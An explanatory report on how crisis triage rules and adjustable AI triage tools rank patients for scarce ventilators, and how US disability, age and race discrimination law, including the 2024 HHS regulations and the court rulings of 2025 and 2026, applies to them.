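# Auditing AI triage tools against anti-discrimination law and crisis standards of care

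## How crisis triage rules rank patients

Triage is the sorting of patients when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who needs it. Normally, an intensive care unit admits whoever needs a bed, and doctors weigh one patient's interests at a time. When a pandemic or disaster leaves a hospital with too few ventilators, someone has to decide who goes without, and most American states have written instructions for making that decision. A procedure for ranking patients in this way, whether on paper or in software, is called a triage rule. Most triage rules combine medical forecasts with a judgment about what the treatment should achieve, such as saving the most people or the most years of life. Officials fix that judgment in advance in a paper rule, but in an AI triage tool it can be a setting that the hospital adjusts.

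### Crisis standards of care and the ventilator shortage

Crisis standards of care are the official guidance for how care changes, and who gets scarce treatment, when demand exceeds supply. The Network for Public Health Law's legal briefing *Crisis Standards of Care* places them at the end of a continuum that runs from conventional care, which centers on the individual patient, through contingency care, which stretches staff and supplies, to crisis care. In crisis care, the aim shifts to the health of the whole population, and some patients may go without treatment that would have helped them.

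In Colorado the governor or a designated health official makes the switch to crisis standards, according to a draft from the first weeks of the pandemic, *Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines for Hospitals for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Governor's Expert Emergency Epidemic Response Committee, 2020). Doctors must follow their normal standards until the switch, after which they can have extra protection from lawsuits. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law (2015) wanted hospitals across the state to adopt its ventilator guidelines together, so that access would not vary between them, but it kept the guidelines voluntary, partly because nobody had tried them in a real emergency. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, a 2020 review of state plans, found that nearly 20 states gave health workers no explicit guidance. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During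 Scarcity* (Ennis, Riggan and colleagues, 2023) found step-by-step triage procedures in 32 of 52 jurisdictions (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico).

Ventilators became the test case in the spring of 2020. Critically ill patients in the first reports from Wuhan needed them to breathe. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) recounts that by March, hospitals in northern Italy were choosing patients for ventilators by age and health, and that late that month the New York City region had about 5% of the world's cases. In Han and Koch's view, stockpiling would not have solved the problem, because hospitals lacked trained staff to run extra machines, used different models and mostly leased them. New York City officials also described shortages of both machines and staff. Ventilators are also hard to share. New York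 State approved equipment for putting two patients on one machine, Colorado Public Radio (2020) reported, but six professional societies discouraged the practice in a joint statement that March. A rule for rationing ventilators already existed, because New York had published draft guidelines in 2007, which other states copied.

### The SOFA score

A triage team needs a quick estimate of how likely each patient is to die, and most states get it from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, a working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine developed the score at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 to measure how badly a patient's organs were failing. Staff grade six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst) and add the grades, for a total between 0 and 24. The thresholds below come from the Colorado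 draft.

| Organ system | What staff measure | Grade 0 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in (PaO2/FiO2, mmHg) | Above 400 | Below 100, on breathing support |
| Blood clotting | Platelets (thousands per microliter) | Above 150 | Below 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Below 1.2 | Above 12 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure and the drugs needed to hold it up | No low pressure | High doses of drugs such as norepinephrine |
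| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, a 15-point test of eye, speech and movement responses | 15 | Below 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or daily urine | Below 1.2 | Above 5, or under 200 mL of urine |

The Governor's Expert Emergency Epidemic Response Committee attached a table of 30-day death rates to turn the total score into a forecast. The rates are 20.2% for a score of 4 or 5, 21.5% for 6 or 7, 33.3% for 8 or 9, 50% for 10 or 11, and 95.2% for 12 or higher. Because they rise unevenly, it matters a good deal where a rule puts its cut-offs. A cut-off between 5 and 6 separates patients whose listed risks are almost the same, but one between 11 and 12 separates patients with a 50% risk of death from those with a 95.2% risk.

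Researchers revised the SOFA score in 2025. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, a guide for clinicians, describes new thresholds within the same six organ systems and the same 0 to 4 grading. The new version predicts death slightly better. Given one patient who died and one who lived, it rates the one who died as sicker about 79% of the time, compared with about 77% for the old version, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. Among the sepsis patients in *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis*, the median score fell from 7 to 6 under the new version, so a hospital that uses the new score with an old triage rule could move some patients across a cut-off even though their condition has not changed.

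### Bands, points and lotteries

New York sorts patients into bands. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law aimed only to save the most lives, and counted a life as saved if the patient survived the present illness. It did not consider longer-term survival because, as Han and Koch explain, predictions of it are open to personal bias and to opinions about a patient's quality of life.

First, the triage officer excludes patients with conditions that cause immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment, such as cardiac arrest that does not respond to it. Second, the remaining patients who need a ventilator fall into three bands by SOFA score. Those at 7 or below have the highest priority, those from 8 to 11 come next, and those at 12 or above get no ventilator while the shortage lasts. A lottery decides between patients in the same band. Third, doctors reassess everyone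 on a ventilator after 48 hours, after 120 hours and then every 48 hours, and a patient who is not improving can lose the ventilator to someone in the top band. The Task Force rejected advanced age as a criterion because it discriminates against older people, but it allowed a child to win a tie against an adult.

Herington, Shand and colleagues applied these bands to 3,707 ventilator admissions at a Rochester hospital system in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* (2024) and found that 86% had scores in the top band. With bands this wide, a lottery would have decided most of those cases in a severe shortage.

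Colorado's committee instead used a point score from 1 to 8, in which lower scores get higher priority. A SOFA score below 6 adds one point, 6 to 9 adds two, 10 to 12 adds three, and above 12 adds four. A modified Charlson Comorbidity Index, which covers chronic illness and age, adds up to four more. In the index, lung disease counts 1; heart failure, dementia and hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) count 2 each; and a tumor that has spread counts 6. Age counts from 1 for people in their fifties to 4 for people over 80. An index of 0 adds no points to the triage score, 1 or 2 adds one, 3 to 5 adds two, 6 or 7 adds three, and above 7 adds four.

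When patients tie, the team gives priority first to children and to health workers and first responders in the pandemic effort. It may then consider late pregnancy, the number of life-years at stake and whether a patient is the only caregiver for a child or a dependent elderly relative. If patients are still tied, the team chooses at random. Each day the team also sets a cut-off score based on how many ventilators it expects to have and how many patients it expects to need them. In one worked example with about four new patients a day, the cut-off is 5 when there are five ventilators and 3 or 4 when there are two. A patient's eligibility can therefore change from one day to the next even if their score stays the same. The committee suggested that hospitals automate the calculation from electronic records where possible.

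A lottery can also be the whole rule. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) programmed a version that draws at random each day among all patients who need a ventilator until the ventilators run out. Supporters value the equal chance it gives everyone, and it needs no forecast that could be biased. But a ventilator may go to someone almost certain to die while a patient with good prospects goes without, which is why the New York Task Force refused to make a lottery its main method. First-come, first-served has the same weakness, and it also favors people who live near a hospital and trust it enough to go early.

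### How often hospitals used these rules

Hospitals have very rarely used crisis triage rules to ration care, as far as anyone has documented. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) that nobody had ever put the state guidelines into practice, and that researchers could not ethically test them on patients in advance. New York City came closest to using such rules in the spring of 2020. The health system that Walsh and colleagues studied owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic, not counting anesthesia machines. Their figures imply a peak of roughly 350 in use, yet every patient in the study received one. In Boston, Beth Israel scored patients in preparation, but supplies lasted and no allocation took place, according to CIDRAP's *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority*.

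Colorado activated part of its crisis standards. CBS4's *Colorado Hospitals To Choose Whether To Opt Into Crisis Standards Of Care* reported that the staffing portion gave hospitals more flexibility and legal protection to stretch their workforce. The state also relaxed its rules for ambulances. The hospital standards, which contain the ranking of patients, went unused through every wave, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado medical experts approve changes to hospital crisis standards* (2022). Emergency doctors asked for them in January 2022, but officials held off, partly because they feared that talk of rationing ventilators would keep sick people at home. Some hospitals adopted their own versions, so the whole record calls for caution, because a state that never activated a rule may not know what every crowded hospital did.

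Most of what researchers know about which patients these rules favor or disadvantage therefore comes from simulation. The usual method takes patients who all received ventilators, applies a rule as if there had been too few, and assumes that anyone denied a ventilator under the rule would have died. Because the real outcomes are known, researchers can count the survivors who would have been denied one. The method's weaknesses are in its assumptions. Analysts commonly treat missing SOFA measurements as normal, and many studies simulate only the first decision, omitting later reassessments at which a patient can lose a ventilator. Walsh and colleagues built a model with daily reassessment for 2,365 patients and eight strategies, but their May 2026 paper describes only the method, with results to be published later.

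### Predictions and value choices

A general form makes the different rules comparable:

priority = a × short-term survival + b × life expectancy

Short-term survival is the chance of surviving the present illness, usually to hospital discharge. Life expectancy is how long the patient would live after that, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The value weights, a and b, set how much each aim counts. Exclusions remove some patients before the ranking starts, and tie-breakers separate patients who rank equally. A value setting is one complete choice of weights, exclusions and tie-breakers.

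The two quantities being weighed are predictions, which a hospital can later check against what happened to its patients. The weights a and b are value choices, because no count of deaths can show how many extra years for one patient justify a lower chance of saving anyone. Tie-breakers are also value choices, and so are cut-offs, which determine which differences in risk the rule ignores. Exclusions combine a prediction about whether a condition is fatal within days with a value choice about how certain death must be before doctors withhold treatment.

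In these terms, New York's rule has b = 0 and groups survival into three bands. Under a pure lottery, both weights are zero and the tie-breaker alone determines the ranking. In Colorado's rule, both weights are nonzero, and the committee labeled its two rows of points "save the most lives" and "save the most life-years." Turning 50 adds one point to an otherwise healthy person's score, the same as a rise in SOFA score from 5 to 6.

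An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on b. Suppose a = 1 − b, so that more weight on life expectancy means less on survival. Suppose also that the tool divides expected remaining years by 50. Patient A is 70, Patient B is 35 and has a neuromuscular disease, and Patient C is 40.

| Patient | Short-term survival | Years left | Years ÷ 50 | Priority at b = 0 | Priority at b = 0.3 | Priority at b = 0.8 |
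|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 14 | 0.28 | 0.800 | 0.644 | 0.384 |
| B | 0.75 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.750 | 0.615 | 0.390 |
| C | 0.65 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.770 |

Raising b from 0 to 0.3 changes the order from A, B, C to C, A, B, although every medical fact is the same. A and C score equally when 0.80 − 0.52b = 0.65 + 0.15b, so b is about 0.22. A hospital with one ventilator gives it to A if b is below that value and to C if b is above it.

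Patient B never ranks first at any value of the weight b. With two ventilators, B gets one when b is below about 0.17. Between 0.17 and 0.71, C gets it instead. Above 0.71, B gets one again because B's one extra year outweighs A's better chance of survival. An auditor who tested only b = 0 and b = 1 would see B treated both times and miss the range in which B goes without a ventilator.

The divisor used to scale years also acts as a hidden weight. If the programmer divides years by 100 instead of 50, first place passes from A to C at a b of about 0.37, so "b = 0.3" cannot be interpreted without knowing the divisor. Prediction errors matter more at some values of b than at others. If B actually had 25 years left, B should rank first for any b between about 0.19 and 0.25, but at b = 0 the error would make no difference.

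The written rules rank the same three people differently again. Suppose A, B and C have SOFA scores of 5, 7 and 8, which fit their survival chances fairly well on Colorado's table. In New York, A and B share the top band and draw lots, and C waits. In Colorado, A gets three points, one for SOFA and two for being 70. B and C get two each, because the index has no entry for neuromuscular disease. The tie-breaker on life-years can then favor C.

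An exclusion would override this arithmetic. Ennis and colleagues found that some states put neuromuscular diseases on lists of conditions that bar patients from treatment or lower their ranking. If a rule barred everyone with B's diagnosis, B would get no treatment, whatever the value of b.

American discrimination law has separate terms for these two disadvantages. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as a disability. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification. Barring B by diagnosis openly raises the problem of disparate treatment. Setting b at 0.3 may create disparate impact, since the formula never mentions disability yet moves B from second place to third. Establishing disparate impact requires comparing many patients with and without disabilities, and judging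 whether the weight on life expectancy is adequately justified. In the settlements of 2020 and 2021, federal civil rights officials had states remove long-term life expectancy from their triage plans.

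## United States laws that apply to triage tools

Those officials worked in the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and their power came from statutes that Congress passed between 1964 and 2010. None of the statutes mentions triage. The statutes protect different traits and give patients different means of enforcement, so one setting of a triage tool can be fairly safe from a race discrimination claim but vulnerable to a disability discrimination claim.

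| Law | Traits | Who must comply | Can a patient sue over a neutral rule's unequal effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Race, color, national origin | Recipients of federal money | No |
| Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act (1973) | Disability | Recipients of federal money | Courts disagree |
| Age Discrimination Act (1975) | Age | Recipients of federal money | Unsettled |
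| Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Disability | State and local governments, and private businesses such as hospitals | Yes against private hospitals; less settled against governments |
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) | All of the above, and sex | Health programs that receive federal money | Most courts follow the older law for the trait in question |

Almost every American hospital takes federal money. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the current Section 1557 regulations cover any provider that receives Medicare payments. A company that only sells triage software usually receives no federal money, so most of these laws do not apply to it and the hospital is responsible for the results.

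### Disability and "meaningful access"

Section 504 protects an "otherwise qualified" person from exclusion "solely by reason of" a disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has similar terms but omits "solely." Both laws define disability to include impairments of major bodily functions, such as immune function. In the preamble to its 2024 Section 504 regulations, HHS wrote that a patient ill enough to need a ventilator and tube feeding would almost certainly meet this definition.

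In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a neutral rule that affected disabled patients more than others. Tennessee's Medicaid program planned to pay for 14 days of hospital care a year instead of 20. Among Medicaid patients who used hospitals, about 27% of those with disabilities had needed more than 14 days, compared with about 8% of the others. The Court unanimously upheld the cut. It assumed, without deciding, that Section 504 reaches some neutral rules with unjustified effects on disabled people, but it refused to treat every unequal effect as discrimination. The test was whether disabled people had "meaningful access" to the benefit. The Court found that they did because they could use the same 14 days as everyone else, and it held that Section 504 did not guarantee them equal health. It added that a state cannot define a benefit in a way that effectively excludes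 disabled people.

How this test applies to ventilators depends on how a court defines the benefit. A hospital could argue that it offers ventilators to the patients most likely to live, and that disabled patients compete for them on the same terms as everyone else. A patient could answer that the benefit is treatment for respiratory failure, and that the hospital has written its preferred outcome into the definition. The patient could also distinguish *Choate*, because Tennessee gave every patient 14 days of hospital coverage, while a triage rule denies some patients a ventilator entirely.

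Federal appeals courts disagree about whether people can sue under Section 504 over a policy's effects alone. In two leading cases with nearly the same facts, people with HIV objected to health plans that steered them to mail-order or selected pharmacies for their drugs. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held in *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019) that Section 504 does not ban disparate impact. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, let the claim proceed in *Doe v. CVS Pharmacy* (2020) because the plan might have denied meaningful access. A year later, in *Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District*, the court confirmed that private plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under both Section 504 and the ADA. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the CVS case, but the parties dropped it in November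 2021.

So Patient B, the 35-year-old with a neuromuscular disease in the earlier example, has different rights in Los Angeles and in Detroit. If a tool weights life expectancy at 0.3 and B drops from second place to third, B can challenge the formula's effect under Section 504 in Los Angeles. In Detroit, B would do better to argue that the hospital discriminated intentionally or refused a reasonable modification, meaning a change to a rule or score that a disabled person needs for equal treatment. The ADA also applies to private hospitals in both cities, and its text bans criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary. Private plaintiffs can win a court order under that part of the ADA, but not damages.

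### The 2024 rules on medical treatment and value assessment

HHS addressed rationing directly in two regulations that took effect in July 2024. Section 84.56 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations forbids disability discrimination in medical treatment, including in the allocation or withdrawal of treatment. A hospital may not deny care because of bias or stereotypes, because it judges that the patient will burden others, or because it believes a disabled person's life is worth less. It also may not deny a disabled patient treatment for a separate condition if it would offer that treatment to a "similarly situated" patient without the disability. It may still refuse treatment for a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason, such as good medical evidence that the treatment is not appropriate for the individual patient.

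In *Bowen v. American Hospital Association* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the mandatory parts of a 1984 HHS rule on the treatment of disabled newborns under Section 504. Some lower courts also reasoned that Section 504 fits badly when the disability is itself the condition under treatment, because there is no nondisabled patient to compare. The provision on separate conditions helps with this objection. For example, a pneumonia patient who has muscular dystrophy can be compared with pneumonia patients who don't.

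In the preamble, HHS confirmed that Section 504 applies both when officials plan crisis standards and when hospitals use them. It then took positions on most features common to triage rules.

| Feature of a triage rule | HHS's position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exclusion by diagnosis | Forbidden unless treatment would be futile for everyone with that type of disability |
| Lower priority for a disability that does not affect short-term survival | Can violate 84.56 |
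| Lower priority because a disability shortens long-term life expectancy | Forbidden |
| Lower priority because a disabled patient may need more of a resource | Can violate 84.56 |
| A score that misreads a disability as a sign of acute illness | May require a reasonable modification |
| A fixed trial period on a ventilator | May require extra time for a patient whose disability slows the response |

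HHS accepted a narrow definition of futility from five critical care societies, under which a treatment is futile only if it has no chance of achieving its intended physical effect. A hospital therefore cannot exclude everyone with Down syndrome from ventilator treatment, because ventilators work for many of them.

HHS ruled out long-term life expectancy mainly because forecasts become less certain the further they reach, and because survival years after discharge has little to do with managing a temporary shortage. It based its legal argument on a companion provision, 84.68(b)(8), which bars criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the program needs them. In a triage formula, b, the weight on life expectancy, therefore has to be zero, at least for years lost to a disability. A tool could try to comply by giving B the life expectancy of a typical 35-year-old. That would remove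 B's disadvantage but leave a large advantage for younger patients, which raises the question of age discrimination.

HHS's position on modifications also affects short-term survival scores. The SOFA score includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives a worse grade to a patient who cannot speak intelligibly or move on command. A person with cerebral palsy may have been unable to do either for decades. HHS wrote that counting such a limitation as a sign of approaching death would likely be discriminatory. It would also require extra time in a ventilator trial for patients with disabilities, unless the change fundamentally altered the trial. The extra time could matter under New York's guidelines, because doctors reassess patients on a fixed schedule.

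Section 84.57, on value assessment, bars a recipient from restricting disabled people's care by using a method that "discounts the value of life extension" because of their disability. It applies most clearly to a tool that counts a year lived with a disability as less than a full year, as quality-adjusted life-years can. A plain count of expected years gives each year full value, so 84.57 does not obviously prohibit it, and a challenge would have to rely on 84.56 and the screening provision. Section 84.57 also covers tools that a hospital uses through "contractual, licensing, or other arrangements," so a hospital cannot defend a discount by pointing out that a vendor programmed it.

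The regulations bind hospitals more firmly than the preamble does. Most of the positions in the table are HHS's explanations of general language in the regulations, and a court could read that language differently. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Few judges have applied either regulation to triage, because hospitals have rarely rationed care under written rules.

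### Whether a lower chance of survival may count

Everyone in this debate agrees that a hospital may not turn a patient away because it thinks a disabled life is less worth living. The case is harder when a disability actually lowers the chance of surviving the present illness. In the earlier example, A had a 0.80 chance of survival and B had a 0.75 chance. Suppose B's neuromuscular disease explains the whole difference, and the hospital has one ventilator.

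Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor who later served as HHS's general counsel, argued in *Who Gets the Ventilator?* (*Yale Law Journal Forum*, 2020) that protocols violate federal law when they explicitly lower people's priority because of existing disabilities. Hospitals often answer that such patients are not "qualified" for the treatment, but Bagenstos replied that providers cannot define people as unqualified because of disabilities that do not affect whether treatment can relieve the condition at hand. He also cited medicine's long record of undervaluing disabled people's lives as a reason to distrust doctors' predictions about them. On this view B has a strong claim, because a ventilator would probably save B's life. Accuracy is not a complete defense, because discrimination law often forbids decisions based on a protected trait even when the trait predicts something, and disability law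 regularly makes institutions bear costs to include people.

Govind Persad, also a law professor, took the other side in the same journal with *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* (2020). He distinguished stereotypes and unsupported exclusions, which the law forbids, from medical evidence about how much a patient stands to benefit. If B's survival chance comes from sound evidence, using it judges B by condition instead of by label, as the law requires. Persad's best argument is that a rule that ignores prognosis saves fewer people, and some of those who die will have disabilities themselves. If a hospital faced the choice between A and B 100 times, always choosing A would save 80 people on average, and tossing a coin would save 77.5.

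A defender of Bagenstos can answer that the burden of saving the 2.5 extra lives falls entirely on people like B. They would lose all 100 ventilators because of a five-point difference that partly reflects the health system's earlier poor treatment of them. Persad's side can reply that a coin toss doesn't repair that earlier treatment. It also helps disabled patients only when their prospects are worse, so a disabled patient with a 0.90 chance would lose priority under it.

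In *Rationing and Disability* (*Washington and Lee Law Review*, 2021), Deborah Hellman and Kate Nicholson questioned the goal of saving the most lives. They argued that even an unbiased effort to do so will predictably reduce access for disabled people and racial minorities, and that under civil rights law, fair access matters as well as the number of lives saved. This argument is harder for Persad to answer, because better evidence does not remove the disadvantage. Its weakness is that it doesn't by itself establish how many lives a state should give up for fairer access. New York's wide bands are one possible compromise, because A and B draw lots there, while a patient with almost no chance of survival still ranks below them.

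HHS took a position between the two sides. It rejected long-term life expectancy, which Persad would have allowed as evidence of benefit, but left room for short-term survival. It did not resolve the case of A and B. The preamble treats a lower ranking as a possible violation if the disability "does not impact short-term mortality." B's disease affects short-term mortality, which suggests that a tool is allowed to count the five points. But the next sentence bars using a disability to allocate treatment for a separate condition unless the disability is so severe that the treatment would not work or the patient would not survive to discharge or shortly afterward. B has a 75% chance of surviving, so under that test the tool is not allowed to count the disease at all.

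This question seldom arises under a paper rule with three bands, because most small differences don't change a patient's band. It arises constantly with an AI tool that ranks patients by predicted survival to the nearest percentage point. The safer reading for a hospital is that large, well-supported differences in short-term survival may count, and that a tool should treat small ones as ties. The regulation fits that reading reasonably well, since two patients with survival chances of 0.80 and 0.75 look "similarly situated" and two with chances of 0.80 and 0.05 do not.

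### Age

The Age Discrimination Act bars recipients of federal money from excluding people from a program because of their age, but its exceptions are broad. A recipient may take age into account when this is necessary to the program's normal operation or to an objective set by statute. It may also rely on reasonable factors other than age, even if older people do worse as a result.

HHS's regulations, in Part 91 of Title 45, narrow both exceptions. A hospital that uses age directly must meet four conditions: age must be used as a measure of some other characteristic, the program must need to measure that characteristic, age must be a reasonable measure of it, and measuring it directly for each person must be impractical. A factor other than age must bear a direct and substantial relationship to the program's operation or statutory objective. The hospital must prove that an exception applies.

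These conditions apply differently depending on why a triage rule uses age. A hospital that uses age as a rough guide to short-term survival must explain why it cannot use individual measurements, some of which the SOFA score already supplies. An age cut-off is very hard to defend on this ground. A statistical model that includes age among many inputs is easier to defend, because age may reflect physical reserve that no routine test measures.

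If a hospital uses age as a proxy for remaining years of life, it can more easily show that measuring those years directly is impractical. But it must also prove that an emergency ventilator program needs to count them. HHS's statement that long-term survival has little to do with a temporary shortage would weaken that defense. The committee that wrote Colorado's rule did aim to save life-years, but its guidelines can't establish a "statutory objective", which has to come from a law passed by an elected legislature.

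Some ethicists would favor younger patients because they have had less chance to live. That argument fails the condition that age stand in for something else, because it uses age for its own sake. However, the regulations presume that special benefits for children or elderly people are necessary to a program's normal operation. This presumption may protect New York's rule that gives a child priority over an adult in a tie. Whether priority for a scarce ventilator counts as a special benefit is an open question.

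In the example with adjustable weights, patient A, who is 70, loses first place to patient C, who is 40, once the weight b exceeds about 0.22. A's shorter life expectancy is mostly due to age, so a hospital would have difficulty arguing that it is a factor other than age. The 2024 disability rules would not help A, who has no disability.

The Age Discrimination Act's weakness is its enforcement process. HHS sends age complaints to mediation first. A person who wants to sue must complain to the agency and then wait up to 180 days, which is too long for a patient who needs a ventilator. A successful suit can win only an order to stop the violation, plus legal fees. The Act is more useful before a crisis, when groups representing older people can challenge a rule that a state has written but not yet used.

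### Race

Title VI forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. For decades HHS's regulations also banned methods that had a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driver's license test, the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. After that, patients could not enforce that ban against a hospital, and only the government could.

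HHS gave up that power in July 2026, when it announced a final rule that immediately ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged racial balancing. LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit aging-services providers, reported that HHS acted without the usual public comment period. The rule also removed a provision that had let recipients give special consideration to race to reach people a program had not served adequately. The Justice Department had made a similar change to its own regulations in December 2025.

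HHS said that OCR will still consider racial disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. This follows *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), under which a court considers a decision's effect, its history, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and what the decision-makers said. A disparity alone is rarely enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court required proof that officials chose a policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, and held that knowing about the harm was not enough.

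An adjustable tool could supply some of that other evidence. Suppose a hospital tests five settings, sees how many Black and white patients each would treat, and picks the one with the widest gap. If it has a documented medical reason, such as more survivors overall, it has a good defense under *Feeney*. If it overrides its own selection procedure and can't explain why, the log of those tests is much more damaging. A hospital that picks a setting to reach a racial target may also face a claim that it intentionally discriminated against the patients who lose out.

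None of this prevents a hospital from measuring outcomes by race. In July 2025, the attorney general issued guidance advising recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, and the law firm Pillsbury noted a tension between that guidance and the Justice Department's rule. The guidance mainly concerned neutral criteria that stand in for race, but following it requires the same kind of measurement.

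Section 1557 still forbids intentional racial discrimination in health programs, and patients can sue over it. In a September 2026 letter on antisemitism, OCR repeated that the duty not to discriminate by race, color or national origin applies under both Section 1557 and Title VI. Claims based on discriminatory effects are much weaker. Section 1557 refers to the older statutes, and most courts have concluded that race claims under it follow Title VI, including the limit from *Sandoval*. In *Rumble v. Fairview Health Services* (2015), a federal court in Minnesota suggested instead that Congress had created one standard for all protected traits, but few judges have followed it.

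It is less clear what OCR itself could still do about racial effects under Section 1557. LeadingAge emphasized that the July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. However, the Section 1557 regulations take their specific prohibitions on race discrimination from those regulations, so removing the ban on discriminatory effects under Title VI probably removed it under Section 1557 too. OCR is also unlikely to test whether the ban still applies while an executive order directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can.

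State law fills part of the gap. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026) pointed out that a matching rule from the Education Department left state civil rights laws in place, and the same is true of HHS's rule. California's Government Code section 11135 covers programs that receive state money and lets people sue over racial effects. It also covers age and disability. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bans methods that have a discriminatory effect by race and lets people sue, but it applies only to state and local government, so it would cover a county hospital but not a private one. Many states have no comparable law, so the racial effects of a triage tool sold nationwide may be grounds for a lawsuit in some states but not others.

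### The duties in 45 CFR 92.210

Section 92.210 of the Section 1557 regulations applies to every "patient care decision support tool," meaning any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. The term includes paper triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* lists what the rule does not cover, including software for scheduling, staffing, supply chains and medical coding. The rule covers a program that ranks patients for ventilators, but probably not one that only forecasts how many ventilators a hospital should order.

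Under the section, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that use "input variables or factors that measure" race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), and to reduce the risk of discrimination from the use of each one. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk have applied since May 2025.

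HHS did not prescribe how to reduce the risk. OCR judges whether a hospital's efforts are reasonable by considering the hospital's size and resources, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital used the tool as intended or customized it. It also considers whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, which the National Law Review says can include reading the medical literature, asking the developer for information or analyzing complaints. A hospital that changes the weights in an adjustable triage tool has customized it and cannot rely fully on tests that the developer ran at the default setting.

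The duty to identify depends on a tool's inputs, but racial errors often have other causes. For example, a model that uses only vital signs and laboratory results might predict that 40% of Black patients will die when 30% actually do, while its predictions for white patients are correct. Black patients would lose priority because of this error, but the duty would not apply on the ground of race because none of the model's inputs measures race. DLA Piper criticized this gap, noting that the rule did not directly address the implicit bias that causes much of the unfairness in medical AI. OCR's letter on Section 1557 and AI also describes the duty as applying to tools that use the protected traits as inputs.

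The same model may also come under the duty because it uses age, as most models that predict survival do. A single age input is enough. Colorado's score, for example, adds points for age. New York's bands use only SOFA, which has no age input but grades the function of the brain, kidneys and other organs. HHS defines disability so broadly that these grades arguably measure it. Once a tool is on the hospital's list, the duty to reduce risk covers discrimination "resulting from the tool's use" and isn't limited to the trait that put the tool there. A hospital that lists a model because it uses age should therefore check its errors by race as well.

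This reading follows the wording closely, but OCR might not enforce it. After the July 2026 rule, the current leadership could say that a racial error without intent is not "discrimination," and that there is no risk to reduce. The listing duty would not cover a model with no input for any protected trait, but the basic ban on discriminating through tools would still apply. In the preamble to the Section 1557 rule, HHS also advised organizations that know or should know a tool could discriminate to look up its inputs or ask the developer about them. For race, then, 92.210 requires a hospital to examine most triage tools but does not clearly require it to fix every error it finds.

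### What survives the court cases of 2025 and 2026

Two lawsuits removed parts of the regulations described above, but not the parts on triage. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi ruled in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, striking down provisions of the Section 1557 rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS listed the affected provisions in a June 2026 Federal Register notice and stated that the other provisions remain in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list.

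*Texas v. Kennedy* came closer to affecting the rules on rationing. Texas, Alaska, Louisiana, Montana and Florida asked a court to strike down the entire 2024 Section 504 rule, which includes 84.56 and 84.57. They objected mainly to the integration mandate, which requires states to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs instead of isolating them in institutions. NPR reported that the Justice Department switched sides during the case and agreed that the mandate should be struck down. Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) proposes striking the section on integration and related passages elsewhere. The proposed order does not mention 84.56 or 84.57. It would also leave in place the provisions on reasonable modifications and screening criteria, because it would remove only paragraph (d) of section 84.68.

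The judge granted the motion on September 23, 2026, according to LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026). Its account of the struck provisions matches the parties' proposal. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund and six other organizations condemned the order in *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), but they too said it leaves the rest of the 2024 rule and Section 504 itself unchanged. No later rule or order appears to have altered 84.56, 84.57 or 92.210. HHS has also proposed revising the Section 504 rule, but the revision concerns whether gender identity disorders count as disabilities.

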